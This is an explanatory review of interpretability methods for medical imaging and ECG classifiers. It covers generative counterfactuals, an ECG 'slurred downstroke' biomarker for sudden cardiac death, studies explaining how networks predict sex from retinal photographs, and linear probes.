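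Sometimes a change to the image flips the prediction and nobody can see why. Lang and colleagues report attributes that their experts could not clearly describe, even when an animation made the change visible. Such a change could be a subtle sign of disease or an adversarial attack. The classifier loss doesn't rule out an attack, since a generator can reduce the loss by adding a faint pattern that moves the prediction as intended. A simple test is to blur the altered image slightly and run the classifier again. A wider vein should still move the prediction after blurring, whereas a pattern of tiny pixel changes often won't.

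Missing signs are the hardest failure to notice because nothing in the output shows that they are missing. A generator learns what is common in its training images and may never draw a rare feature, even if the classifier relies on it. DeGrave and colleagues report that their audit could reveal little about patches, for example. Checking whether the generator draws known signs is a partial test. StylEx drew cataract spokes, although only 4.5% of the training photographs for that task showed a cataract. That is encouraging for signs of similar frequency, but not for a sign that appears in only a handful of patients. StylEx could also miss a real sign controlled by the 2,048 coordinates that the researchers discarded.

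### Explaining one black box with another

More generally, the generator is also a network that nobody can read, so a counterfactual may reflect what the generator learned as well as what the classifier learned. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and proposes a method with no generator.

Their method starts from images that the classifier has labelled as diseased. A program called ReX covers parts of each image and reruns the classifier, looking for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the label. To explain a "healthy" image, the method then:

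1. finds the most similar diseased image and the pixel set that ReX found for it;
2. places a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the centre of where that pixel set lies;
3. moves the pixels inside the rectangle step by step towards values from the set, rerunning the classifier each time;
4. tries a larger rectangle if the label doesn't change;
5. smooths the edges of the patch once it does.

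The method always gives the same result for the same inputs, and a user can choose where to put the rectangle. Kelly and colleagues tested it on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that classifiers had labelled negative. The best version changed the label of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images while keeping them fairly close to the originals. A GAN and a diffusion model did worse at these distances. When allowed larger changes, they succeeded more often on skin images, but sometimes by replacing much of the picture.

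The GAN's counterfactuals for brain scans differed more from their originals, pixel by pixel, than 99% of pairs of different scans differ from each other. They were also unusually similar to one another, which suggests that the GAN had learned to turn every scan into much the same "tumour" picture. Comparing the distances between images before and after editing is an easy way to catch this failure.

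This is a fair warning about generators trained on little data, but it is weaker evidence about StylEx, which Kelly and colleagues did not test. They used brain scans from 110 patients and 1,250 skin images, whereas Lang and colleagues had over 100,000 images of each type. Kelly and colleagues also ran both generators with default settings, and more tuning might have helped.

ReX doesn't use a generator, but it still requires an arbitrary choice. It covers pixels with a fixed value, typically zero, so its results can depend on that value, much as integrated gradients depend on a baseline. The method also deliberately gives up realism. Kelly and colleagues argue that an audit should reveal what flips the classifier, whether or not it looks like disease. A hospital would want to know if a grey smudge is enough for a diagnosis of "tumour", but the smudge would not provide a hypothesis about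 tumours.

The method also transfers only brightness and colour, not shape, because it sorts the borrowed pixel values and discards their positions. This limitation matters more for discovery. The method could show that a classifier responds to a brighter patch in a given place, but it has no direct way to draw a wider vein or a spoke in a lens, the kind of change that gave Lang and colleagues their clearest results. A generator is still the better tool for finding new signs of disease, provided that someone then measures the proposed sign in real images.

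## A worked case: an electrocardiogram sign of sudden cardiac death

Doctors have read electrocardiograms (ECGs) for more than a century, so a new visible sign in one would be surprising. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues reported one in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning* (*Nature*, June 2026). They trained a network to predict sudden cardiac death, used a generative model to draw the ECG changes that raised the predicted risk, and turned one of those changes into a measurement that can be made without either model.

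An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A standard recording has 12 leads, each showing the activity from a different direction. The tall spike recorded with each heartbeat is the QRS complex, which appears as electricity spreads through the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Its upward peak is the R wave, and a dip below the baseline after that peak is an S wave.

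Sudden cardiac death often follows ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation, rhythms that an implanted defibrillator can stop with a shock. To decide who needs a defibrillator, doctors rely mainly on the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. This fraction is usually 55% to 70%, and a low value means the muscle is weak, according to Code & Cure's *How Deep Learning Finds Hidden Clues In A Standard EKG*, a podcast episode about the study. Many people who die suddenly had a normal value or never had the test. Many other people receive a defibrillator they don't need. Obermeyer and Gossen estimate in their slides, *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, that two-thirds of the devices never fire.

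### Predicting sudden death

The training data came from 441,614 ECGs recorded in Halland, a region of Sweden, and linked to death certificates. Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology* reports roughly 180,000 patients. The model was a 64-layer residual network, a standard design.

Because sudden cardiac death is rare, the team also trained the network on related tasks. One was to predict which patients had a low ejection fraction. Another was to predict, among patients who died within a year, which ones died of sudden cardiac death. The network can't do well on that task just by detecting that a patient is close to death, because all of these patients died within the year.

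Patient Care Online's *Artificial Intelligence ECG Model Identifies Patients at Higher Risk* (2026) reports the published results for 119,541 ECGs from 35,885 patients under 80. The AUROC was 0.872. The network classed 2.2% of the sample as high-risk, and 7.0% of this group had sudden cardiac death within a year. A low ejection fraction identified 1.9% of the sample, with a rate of 4.6%. The two groups were mostly different people, since only 13.9% of the network's high-risk group had a known low ejection fraction. Among patients with a measured, normal ejection fraction, the network identified a group with a rate of 6.4%.

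Most sudden deaths still happen outside the high-risk group. In an earlier version of the study, that group contained 20.4% of the ECGs that preceded a sudden cardiac death within a year, while the group with a low ejection fraction contained 18.1%. These figures come from the article's *Peer Review File*.

### The lockbox

The team had randomly split the Swedish patients into three groups. They trained the network on 30%, tested it on another 30%, and did not open the remaining 40%, which they called the lockbox.

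Researchers can overfit a test set without training on it if they try many versions of a model and keep the ones that score best on the test patients, because some of those versions will have scored well by luck. The team had plenty of time for this to happen. Stanford APARC's *(Machine) Learning About Sudden Cardiac Death* (2024), an announcement of a February 2024 talk, already describes Swedish and Taiwanese results and a generative model. The second group of patients also contained few deaths. All 538 of the relevant ECGs came from 112 people who died of sudden cardiac death.

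The team told *Nature* that if the review went well, they would retrain the network on the first 60% in exactly the same way, freeze it, and repeat the main analyses on the lockbox. They acknowledged that the editors might change their minds if the results got worse, but the results improved.

| Result | Earlier version | Published version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC for sudden cardiac death, Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
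| Size of the high-risk group | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Yearly rate of sudden cardiac death in that group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| AUROC for dangerous heart rhythms, US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUROC for arrests caused by heart rhythm, Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |

The improvement probably came from training on twice as many patients. The improvement also makes it very unlikely that the network's accuracy was due to overfitting to the earlier test patients. But the lockbox patients also came from Halland, so testing on them could not detect a shortcut that works throughout the region.

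### Testing the network in the US and Taiwan

The US data recorded ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation instead of sudden deaths. The riskiest 2.2% of US ECGs had a 29.1% yearly rate of these rhythms, compared with 3.8% overall. The Taiwanese data came from a hospital registry of cardiac arrests. The task there was to distinguish patients who would later have an arrest caused by their heart rhythm from a comparison group.

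One referee called these tests "forced" because the patients and outcomes differed so much from the Swedish ones, and suggested moving the tests to the supplement or dropping them. The team kept them, arguing that no single definition of sudden cardiac death is perfect. This is a good argument, because we would not expect a network that had learned how Swedish doctors fill in death certificates to predict heart rhythms recorded in American hospitals.

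The network's risk threshold did not transfer as well. In the earlier version, the same cutoff classified 1.8% of Swedish ECGs as high-risk but 22.6% of US ones. A hospital in another country would have to decide for itself how many patients to follow up.

The Taiwanese registry also made it possible to run the control proposed earlier, checking whether the network predicts arrests unrelated to heart rhythm. In the earlier version, its AUROC was 0.585 for those arrests (95% confidence interval 0.545 to 0.662) and 0.769 for arrests caused by heart rhythm. A network that detected general frailty should have done well on both, so this difference is some of the best evidence that the network had learned something about heart rhythm.

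In the Swedish data, as predicted risk rose, dangerous rhythms made up a smaller share of the recorded events and sudden deaths made up a larger share. A referee asked whether, at the highest predicted risks, the network was identifying deaths that no defibrillator could prevent. The team replied that the riskiest patients may die before anyone records their heart rhythm, and showed by simulation that about 10% less testing in the riskiest tenth of patients could produce the pattern. The simulation does not establish that this explanation is correct, and the team agreed to mention both possibilities in the article.

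### Morphing a heartbeat

Mullainathan, who co-wrote the electrocardiogram study, had already used a similar method on faces. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Ludwig and Mullainathan trained a network to predict from a defendant's mugshot whether a judge would jail that person before trial. They then morphed faces to change the prediction and asked people to describe the difference. This produced two hypotheses, that judges are less likely to jail defendants who look well-groomed and those who have fuller faces. Both features predicted judges' real decisions, even after accounting for demographics and facial traits known from psychology.

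For heartbeats, the team trained a variational autoencoder, a generator that compresses a heartbeat into a list of numbers and redraws it from that list. Obermeyer, in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, outlines the procedure:

1. Encode a real patient's ECG.
2. Use the predictive network to find which small change would raise the predicted risk fastest.
3. Make that change and redraw the ECG.
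4. Repeat.

If z is the list of numbers, G the generator, f the predicted risk and η a small step size, each round can be written as

z_new = z + η ∇f(G(z))

As in StylEx, the generator keeps the results realistic. Code & Cure reports that several thousand of these steps together make a film of a low-risk heartbeat turning into a high-risk one.

A heatmap would have shown only which part of the electrocardiogram to look at. In *Sudden cardiac arrest prediction via deep learning electrocardiogram analysis*, Oberdier, Neri and colleagues found that their own network relied mostly on the QRS complex, but cardiologists measure many features of the QRS complex, and knowing the region alone doesn't identify which of them matter.

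The film showed several changes at once, including two that cardiologists already knew. The heart's electrical axis, the average direction the electricity travels, turned to the left, and the R wave grew less than usual from one chest lead to the next. The new change was in a lead called aVL. In a low-risk heartbeat, the line falls steeply from the R peak, dips below the baseline and comes back up. In a high-risk heartbeat, it falls slowly and never goes below the baseline, a pattern the team calls a slurred downstroke.

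Recovering known signs is encouraging, as it was for StylEx. But this method simultaneously changes everything that raises the risk, so the film can't show how much the slur contributes by itself. It therefore only partly establishes that the sign is faithful to the network (level 1). A stronger test would change only the slur in a real ECG and rerun the network, much as the colour shift isolated pinkness in the skin-cancer audit.

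### Turning the slur into a number

The team measured the slur using first and second differences. The first difference is the change in voltage from one sample to the next, and the second difference is the change in the first difference. Both are large when the line drops steeply and then turns back up, and small when it sinks gradually.

Suppose four samples from the end of a low-risk QRS complex are 0.40, 0.10, −0.10 and 0.00 millivolts. The first differences are −0.30, −0.20 and 0.10, and their absolute values add up to 0.60. The second differences are 0.10 and 0.30, which add up to 0.40. For a slurred heartbeat with samples of 0.40, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.05, the totals are only 0.35 and 0.08. These numbers are invented, but the team's slides also show lower running totals for the high-risk heartbeat.

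Anyone with a digital ECG can calculate these differences, which makes the slur a human-checkable mechanism in the broad sense used here. According to Obermeyer's slides, these differences predict sudden death or dangerous rhythms in Sweden, Taiwan and California. That puts the link between the slur and these outcomes at level 3, although the same team did all the tests.

The link is weak, however. In the earlier Swedish data, each of the two differences in lead aVL had an AUROC of 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the network. Of the 1.8% of ECGs that looked riskiest by these measures, about 1.5% preceded a sudden cardiac death within a year. That is roughly three times the average rate, but only a quarter of the rate in the network's high-risk group. Most of what the network uses is still unexplained, and the team says it highlights the differences as a source of physiological hypotheses, not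 for their predictive power.

### Could one lead matter so much?

A referee was surprised that a change in a single lead could have such a strong effect, and asked how well the other leads performed. The team ran two new analyses.

First, they calculated the differences in every lead. Most leads did about as well as aVL, and some had a higher AUROC. In lead III, for example, the first difference reached 0.61 and the second 0.63. They then trained 12 new networks, each on one lead. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, with aVL at 0.79. The full network was much better at finding the patients at the very highest risk, so combining leads helps, but no single lead was essential.

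The team had not expected this. They now think that people notice the change most easily in aVL, and that the signal comes from a process spread throughout the heart muscle. The first claim is well supported. The second needs more care, because six of the 12 leads, including aVL and III, are calculated from the same three electrodes and so must share information. The chest leads V5 and V6 are better evidence for it, because each has its own electrode and the differences worked about as well there.

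The experts who watched the film had therefore described a real change but located it too narrowly. Without the referee's question, cardiologists might have looked for a problem specific to the part of the heart that aVL faces.

### Is it an old sign with a new name?

Another referee pointed out that a missing S wave in aVL goes along with left axis deviation, in which the heart's electrical axis points unusually far to the left. If the slur were only a side effect of this deviation, the team would have rediscovered a sign that cardiologists already knew.

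The team responded with regressions that included both the axis and one of the differences, along with heart rate, QRS duration and other standard measurements. The average risk of sudden cardiac death was 0.52%. In aVL, a first difference one standard deviation lower was associated with a risk 0.10 percentage points higher, and the corresponding figure for the axis was 0.08. The first difference therefore adds about as much information as the axis.

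The team presents the two measures as a pair in its summary, but only the first difference has consistent support. After these adjustments, the second difference in lead aVL had a statistically significant relationship with dangerous rhythms but not with sudden cardiac death. Across all 12 leads, a lower first difference was associated with significantly more sudden deaths in nine and significantly fewer in none. The second difference had a significant relationship with sudden death in the expected direction in three leads and in the opposite direction in three others.

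The team also compared the slur with other known signs. Fragmented QRS complexes have extra notches, which should raise the differences instead of lowering them. Late potentials, faint signals after the QRS complex, are too small to see on a standard ECG. A delayed R peak was no more common in high-risk heartbeats.

The height of the QRS complex is a more serious alternative explanation, and the team does not list it among its adjustments. If every voltage in the low-risk example above were halved, the first total would fall from 0.60 to 0.30, below the slurred heartbeat's 0.35, with no change in shape. Low voltage has many causes, including body fat and fluid around the heart. Unless the calculation corrects for height, some of the first difference's predictive power could come from small heartbeats instead of slurred ones. Dividing each heartbeat by its own peak before taking the differences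 would test this.

### Is scarring the cause?

The team proposes that the cause is diffuse fibrosis, fine scarring spread through the heart muscle. A lead registers only the part of an electrical wave that travels along the lead's direction. That part is proportional to cos θ, where θ is the angle between the wave and the lead, so it is halved at 60 degrees and zero at 90. If scars scatter the wave as it crosses the heart, more of it travels across the lead and the signal fades out. Obermeyer's slides include a simple simulation in which adding obstacles had this effect. Scarring can also cause dangerous rhythms, so it could explain both the slur and the deaths.

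Among patients who had also had cardiac MRI scans, Obermeyer and Gossen report mild, diffuse enhancement, a sign of scarring, in 33% of the high-risk patients and none of the others. The slides don't give the number of patients scanned, and doctors order these scans for people they already worry about, so the scanned patients may be unusual.

The comparison also tests the slur only indirectly, because it groups patients by the network's prediction, which depends on much more than the slur. Scarring could raise the predicted risk through the axis or some other feature, and the slur could have a different cause. A better comparison would take patients with similar predicted risk and check whether those with more slurring have more scarring.

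One referee asked the team to label the fibrosis hypothesis as speculative, and the team agreed. Obermeyer told Scientific American that biopsies have yet to confirm it. The team is linking its data to biopsy results from Lund, which should test the hypothesis more directly. For now, fibrosis is a plausible explanation at level 0 with some preliminary evidence.

### Would defibrillators help?

High-risk patients who already had defibrillators died of sudden cardiac death 54.4% less often than expected. Obermeyer and Gossen show the calculation for an earlier version. The baseline yearly rate was 0.44%. Being in the high-risk group added 5.41 percentage points, and having a defibrillator added 0.54, presumably because doctors give defibrillators to patients they consider at risk. The expected rate for patients with both was therefore 6.39%. The actual rate was 3.43 points lower, a reduction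 of 54%.

The study was observational, and a second result in the same slides suggests that patients with and without defibrillators differed in other ways. A defibrillator prevents deaths from dangerous heart rhythms, so deaths from all causes should fall by about as much as sudden cardiac deaths. Among high-risk patients, deaths from all causes fell by 13.7 percentage points, four times as much as sudden cardiac deaths. Death certificates may have missed some deaths caused by heart rhythm, but it seems more likely that doctors chose healthier patients for the implants, since they have little reason to operate on someone who will soon die of something else.

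The team defends its method mainly by showing that, in patients with a low ejection fraction, it gives a result close to that of randomised trials. But the two reductions were similar in those patients, at 1.9 and 2.5 points, so the method may work for them and still be inaccurate for the network's high-risk group. The defibrillator result does not raise the network's predictions to level 4 and is not evidence about the slur. The team agrees that randomised trials are necessary.

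### Who else can check it?

The team has not released the trained network, citing uncertainty about how European privacy law applies to it. They have released code, and *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered via deep learning*, by alexmschubert, demonstrates it on the openly available Taiwanese data. Other groups can't run the original network, but they can repeat the method and test the slur on any collection of ECGs linked to records of later deaths.

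Outside opinion is favourable but cautious. Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote an enthusiastic commentary in *Nature*, but had also reviewed the paper for the journal. Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest prevention centre at Cedars-Sinai and was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that much more research is needed before doctors use such findings to decide which patients get defibrillators. Dockrill's November article on the study, *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death* (2026), mentions no replication by another group.

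The team's next study will run the network on stored ECGs in Sweden, the US and Taiwan, then give wearable monitors to a random sample of high-risk patients and some low-risk ones for two to four weeks. This will show whether the network can find people with undetected dangerous rhythms. To test the slur as well, the team would need to choose some patients by their first differences rather than the network's score.

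## One puzzle, several methods: how a retina reveals sex

Eye doctors did not know they could tell a man's retina from a woman's until a neural network did so almost perfectly. Several groups have since tried to explain how the network does it, each with a different method. Predicting sex this way has no medical use, but the labels are reliable and plentiful, so it is a good problem for comparing these methods.

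A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye. The optic disc is the pale spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the main blood vessels fan out from it. The macula is the area used for detailed vision, with the fovea at its centre. The choroid, a layer of vessels behind the retina, shows through in some eyes.

### The prediction and its replications

In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients in UK Biobank, a British research study, and EyePACS, a US screening service for diabetic eye disease. On new patients, the AUROC for sex was 0.97 for both sources, even though the British patients were mostly white and without diabetes and the American patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. But both sources had supplied training images, so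 neither was an outside test.

In 2021, Korot and colleagues tested their network on 252 photographs from a London eye hospital, many of which showed disease at the fovea. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network had an AUROC of 0.93 on UK Biobank, but its accuracy fell from 86.5% there to 78.6% on the hospital photographs. Accuracy was 69.4% in the diseased eyes and 85.4% in the others, so disease probably explains most of the drop.

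Other groups have reproduced the basic result. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, reached 82.9% accuracy on UK Biobank and released their network. In 2026, *The German National Cohort* reported that, on new German data, seven network designs all predicted sex about as well as earlier studies had. Small datasets give much weaker results. Berk, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from small data*, trained on about 2,500 images and reached an AUROC of at most 0.72.

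Dieck and colleagues mention a whimsical suggestion that the networks detect mascara or eyelashes. Makeup could be a shortcut in many countries, so replication alone does not rule it out. But the evidence about where the networks find their signal makes this explanation unlikely.

### Where the signal is

To produce heatmaps, Poplin and colleagues trained smaller, less accurate networks, one for each prediction. Three ophthalmologists then noted what 100 maps per prediction highlighted, without knowing which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. The vessel figure means little, because maps for age and systolic blood pressure highlighted vessels even more often (95% and 98%). The disc is more distinctive, because the maps for every other prediction highlighted it in at most 33% of cases. All these maps come from the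 smaller networks, so they may not show how the networks that scored 0.97 work.

Dieck and colleagues covered parts of each photograph with grey squares and reran their network. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the network's output in 80% of 120 photographs, and covering the centre of the macula did so in about half. Eyelashes probably don't explain these effects, because they would be more likely to show at the edge of the picture.

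Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) used BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and then combines the scores. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) report in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* that the optic disc supplied most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female". BagNet can't compare distant parts of the eye, so some of the signal must be in local detail.

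These three methods agree on the disc, and two also identify the macula, but they leave open which property matters.

### From a region to a measurement

To find that property, Dieck and colleagues marked the disc and fovea in 15,000 photographs and tested whether the size, position or spacing of the two could separate men from women. The distributions largely overlapped. They then looked through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly with a high score, and turned their attention to the vessels leaving the disc. The angle between certain main vessels tended to be narrower in women.

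They also tested a genetic explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might give the retina a patchy pattern. People with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome and so can't have this pattern. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome as female, so it does not need the patchy pattern.

Yamashita and colleagues had instead started with features that ophthalmologists already knew. They measured vessel paths, the shape of the optic disc and the colour around it, and combined these measurements in a logistic regression. Delavari and colleagues give the result as 77.9% accuracy, but *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2023) makes clear that it was an AUROC of 0.779, from 112 young adult eyes.

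Delavari and colleagues object that the original study compared about 40 measurements without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant by chance. The objection is fair for the individual differences but matters less for the AUROC, because each eye was scored by a model fitted to the other eyes.

The approach also worked in a larger group of 1,653 healthy eyes from people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima, where 42 measurements gave an AUROC of 0.80. In *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters*, Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2024) summarise the differences found across their studies. Women tend to have a more oval disc, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener colour around the disc.

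The differences may develop around puberty. Yamashita and colleagues followed 109 children and refitted their model each year. The AUROC was 0.56 at age 8.5, 0.46 at 9.5, 0.66 at 10.5 and 0.73 at 11.5. The rise is consistent with an effect of sex hormones, but the early figures are unreliable. The 0.46 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and an earlier analysis of 119 eyes at age 8.5 gave 0.63 rather than 0.56.

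In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues looked for indirect signs of hormones in the Kumejima data. Women over 50 with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more "feminine" retinas. But when they analysed all the factors together, only sex was related to the score. The hormone explanation therefore has little support beyond the timing in children.

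### Fourteen hypotheses from one network

Delavari and colleagues used a network's visualisations only to generate ideas, which they then tested on photographs the network had never seen. They trained the network on part of a set of 4,746 images of healthy eyes. Of these, 3,146 came from ODIR, a public collection from many hospitals, and 1,600 from Vancouver General Hospital. The network's AUROC was 0.66 on held-out ODIR images and 0.73 on held-out Vancouver images.

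They made Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps, which can look convincing even when a network's weights are random. They also used activation maximisation, which changes a photograph step by step to increase the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures resembling vessels, and their optic discs became sharper. In the "female" versions, the disc faded.

The researchers wrote 14 hypotheses based on these pictures. Four were about the disc and the ring around it, for example that the ring is darker in men. Six predicted that vessels cover more of the retina, or of a particular part of it, in men. Three predicted a longer and more branched vessel network in men, and one predicted a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women.

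They tested all 14 on 100 new images, then tested nine of them on another 400. The table gives the effect sizes, the differences between the male and female averages in standard deviations. The last column is corrected for the nine tests.

| Measurement | Effect in 100 images | Effect in 400 images | Corrected p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Number of nodes in the vessel network | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
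| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Size of the disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Vessel coverage, upper quarter on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02, reversed | 0.42 |
| Vessel coverage, lower quarter on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05, reversed | 0.40 |
| Brightness of the ring around the disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |

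Five differences held up when retested. Men's vessels were longer, had more nodes and branches, and covered more of one quarter of the retina. The ring around the disc was also darker in men. A tenth difference, vessel coverage of the macula, also had a p-value below 0.05 in the first test, but the researchers did not retest it.

Eight of the nine effects shrank by more than two-thirds. Some shrinkage is normal, because effects selected in a small first test tend to be exaggerated by chance. But with about 50 images from each sex, chance would rarely turn an effect of 0.3 into one of about 1, so the two sets of images may also have differed in some other way. The ninth effect, for the ring around the disc, was the smallest at first but shrank by only about 30%.

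The evidence for the five is weaker than the published p-values suggest, for two reasons. First, the p-values match one-sided tests, which is defensible because each hypothesis predicted a direction. Two-sided tests would double them, and vessel length and vessel coverage would no longer be significant. Second, the 500 test images came from only 367 patients. Two eyes of the same person tend to be alike, but the p-values appear to have been calculated as if every image were independent.

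Both test sets came from Vancouver General Hospital, which also supplied training images, so the study confirms the five differences only to level 2. It also skips level 1, because nobody darkened the ring in a photograph and reran the network. The network may therefore not use these features.

### Teaching people to see it

Delavari and colleagues then tested whether people could learn the differences. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each with one male and one female eye, and asked them to pick the male eye. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. After about 15 minutes of training, in which they heard descriptions of the new features and practised on 50 pairs with feedback, they scored 65.9%. Thirty-one people with no medical experience of retinas improved from 52.0% to 66.2%.

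The AUROC measures how often the male eye is correctly picked from a pair, so 65.9% corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66, which is close to the network's performance. Delavari and colleagues take this as a sign that people had adopted all the knowledge extracted from the network.

A rough calculation suggests that they may also have learned something else. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both sexes, an effect of d gives an AUROC of

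AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The largest effect in the 400 images, 0.30, gives only 0.58. Combining all five would give about 0.65 if they were independent, but the numbers of nodes and branches and the total length all describe the same vessel network. The real figure is probably nearer 0.6. People who scored 66% may have picked up other cues from the practice pairs. A comparison group that practised with feedback but heard no descriptions would have shown how much the named features helped.

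Dieck and colleagues had less success with an online quiz that taught people to judge the angle between veins. The 210 participants averaged 54%, though the best scored around 70%. They classified photographs one at a time, which is harder than choosing between two. By the same bell-curve reasoning, 66% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single photographs, which is still better than the quiz average.

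### The vessels behind the retina

Lang and colleagues used StylEx, their generator of altered images, to examine several classifiers, including one that predicted sex from UK Biobank retinal photographs. Making the choroidal vessels more visible raised the predicted chance that the patient was male, which they describe as the opposite of what earlier research had suggested. Their panel suspected that the cause was specific to the dataset, such as a difference between its men and women in short-sightedness or pigmentation.

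Measurements by Yamashita and colleagues agree with StylEx, however. They found stronger tessellation, meaning that the choroidal vessels show through more, around the disc in young men than in young women, and the same difference in the 11-year-olds they studied. Their index, the share of red in the image's colour, measures visible vessels only indirectly. Still, finding the same direction of difference in British and Japanese eyes makes it less likely that the StylEx result is peculiar to UK Biobank.

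The panel's suggestion about short-sightedness could be right even if the difference is real. Short-sighted eyes tend to be longer, and tessellation increases with eye length. In the Kumejima study, men's eyes averaged 23.7 mm long and women's 23.3 mm. Within each sex, longer eyes had slightly more "masculine" retinas, but the correlations were about 0.12, so length explained less than 2% of the variation in the overall score. Comparing the choroidal vessels of men and women whose eyes are the same length would test the suggestion directly.

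Newer image generators could help, but nobody seems to have used them to study sex differences in the retina. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, made realistic retinal counterfactuals with a diffusion model. Their classifiers detect diabetic retinopathy and other eye diseases, so the images don't show how male and female retinas differ. The dataset they used also records each patient's sex, so they could train a sex classifier on it and apply the same method.

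A 2025 study, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, predicted sex from images of eyes already damaged by diabetes. Its networks did at least as well as earlier ones trained on similarly small datasets. The study suggests that the disease may add further differences between the sexes. Alternatively, the men and women in the dataset may have reached different stages of the disease.

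### Comparing the answers

| Proposed difference | Support | Main doubt | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Area around the disc is darker or less green in men | Yamashita and colleagues in Japan; Delavari and colleagues in Canada | Eye length may be the cause | 3 |
| Main vessels run closer together in women | Dieck and colleagues in the UK; Yamashita and colleagues in Japan | A patch-based network can't measure it | 3 |
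| Choroidal vessels are more visible in men | Lang and colleagues; a related colour index in Japan | Eye length or pigmentation | 1, with indirect support at 3 |
| Vessels have more branches in men | Delavari and colleagues | The effect shrank by about three-quarters | 2 |
| Disc is more oval in women | Yamashita and colleagues | Only one team has reported it | 2 |

The first and third rows may describe the same thing. A tessellated eye is redder, and green counts for most of the brightness when software converts a photograph to grey. More visible choroidal vessels would therefore also make the ring around the disc look darker.

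Colour can't be the whole explanation. Dieck and colleagues evened out most colour differences in their photographs, and their network still reached 82.9% accuracy. Its predictions overlapped little with those made from the unprocessed photographs, which suggests that colour is informative but that a network can do well without much of it. The vessel angles can't be the whole explanation either, since a network given only small patches of the image also detects evidence of sex.

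The best set of named features, the 42 measurements from Kumejima, has an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.97 for the network. That is about two-thirds of the network's advantage over guessing, but the measurements put about 20 of every 100 male–female pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 3 for the network. The figures also come from different people and cameras. A fair comparison would take the 42 measurements from the photographs used to test the network, then check how well the network separates men and women whose measurements match. If its AUROC stayed near 0.97 in those matched pairs, the named features would explain very little of what the network does.

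Some of the missing signal may come from retinal thickness. The review describes a study by Munk and colleagues in which the AUROC for sex was 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans, which show the retina's layers. Thickness might slightly affect how a photograph looks, but nobody has identified a visible sign of it that explains the networks' accuracy.

The signal is also hard to find inside a general-purpose model. *Shortcut or Overlap* (Sharma, 2026) tested RETFound, a model pretrained on 1.6 million retinal images, by training simple classifiers to predict sex from its internal activations. They reached an AUROC of 0.62 on ODIR and 0.73 on a smaller collection, whereas the same test on chest X-ray models gave 0.99. The low scores may be partly due to the data, since Delavari and colleagues reached only 0.66 on ODIR with a network trained specifically to predict sex.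 Their 14 hypotheses came from that network, which had learned only a small part of what the best networks learn. Repeating their procedure with the network that Dieck and colleagues released would be an easy way to look for the rest.

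## Concept discovery: naming the properties a model has learned

Concept discovery searches a network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a prediction, for properties that people can name. One version uses simple classifiers, like those that tested RETFound's activations for sex, but somebody has to choose the property beforehand. Other versions don't require this, so they are more useful for finding signs that nobody has described.

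### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a small model that reads one property from the activations of one layer. If h is the list of activations for an input, the probe estimates the probability that the property is present as

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers fit w and b on labelled examples without changing the network, then test the probe on new examples. For a quantity such as a length, they leave out σ and predict the number directly.

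A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Suppose a skin-cancer network has a layer with two units, where h₁ records how dark a mole is and h₂ records how much hair surrounds it, and the network's output is 3h₁. A probe with w = (0, 1) recovers the amount of hair perfectly, even though hair has no effect on the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a mismatch between a study's measurements and its claims.

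To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to bring in the output. Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a way to do this called TCAV, or testing with concept activation vectors:

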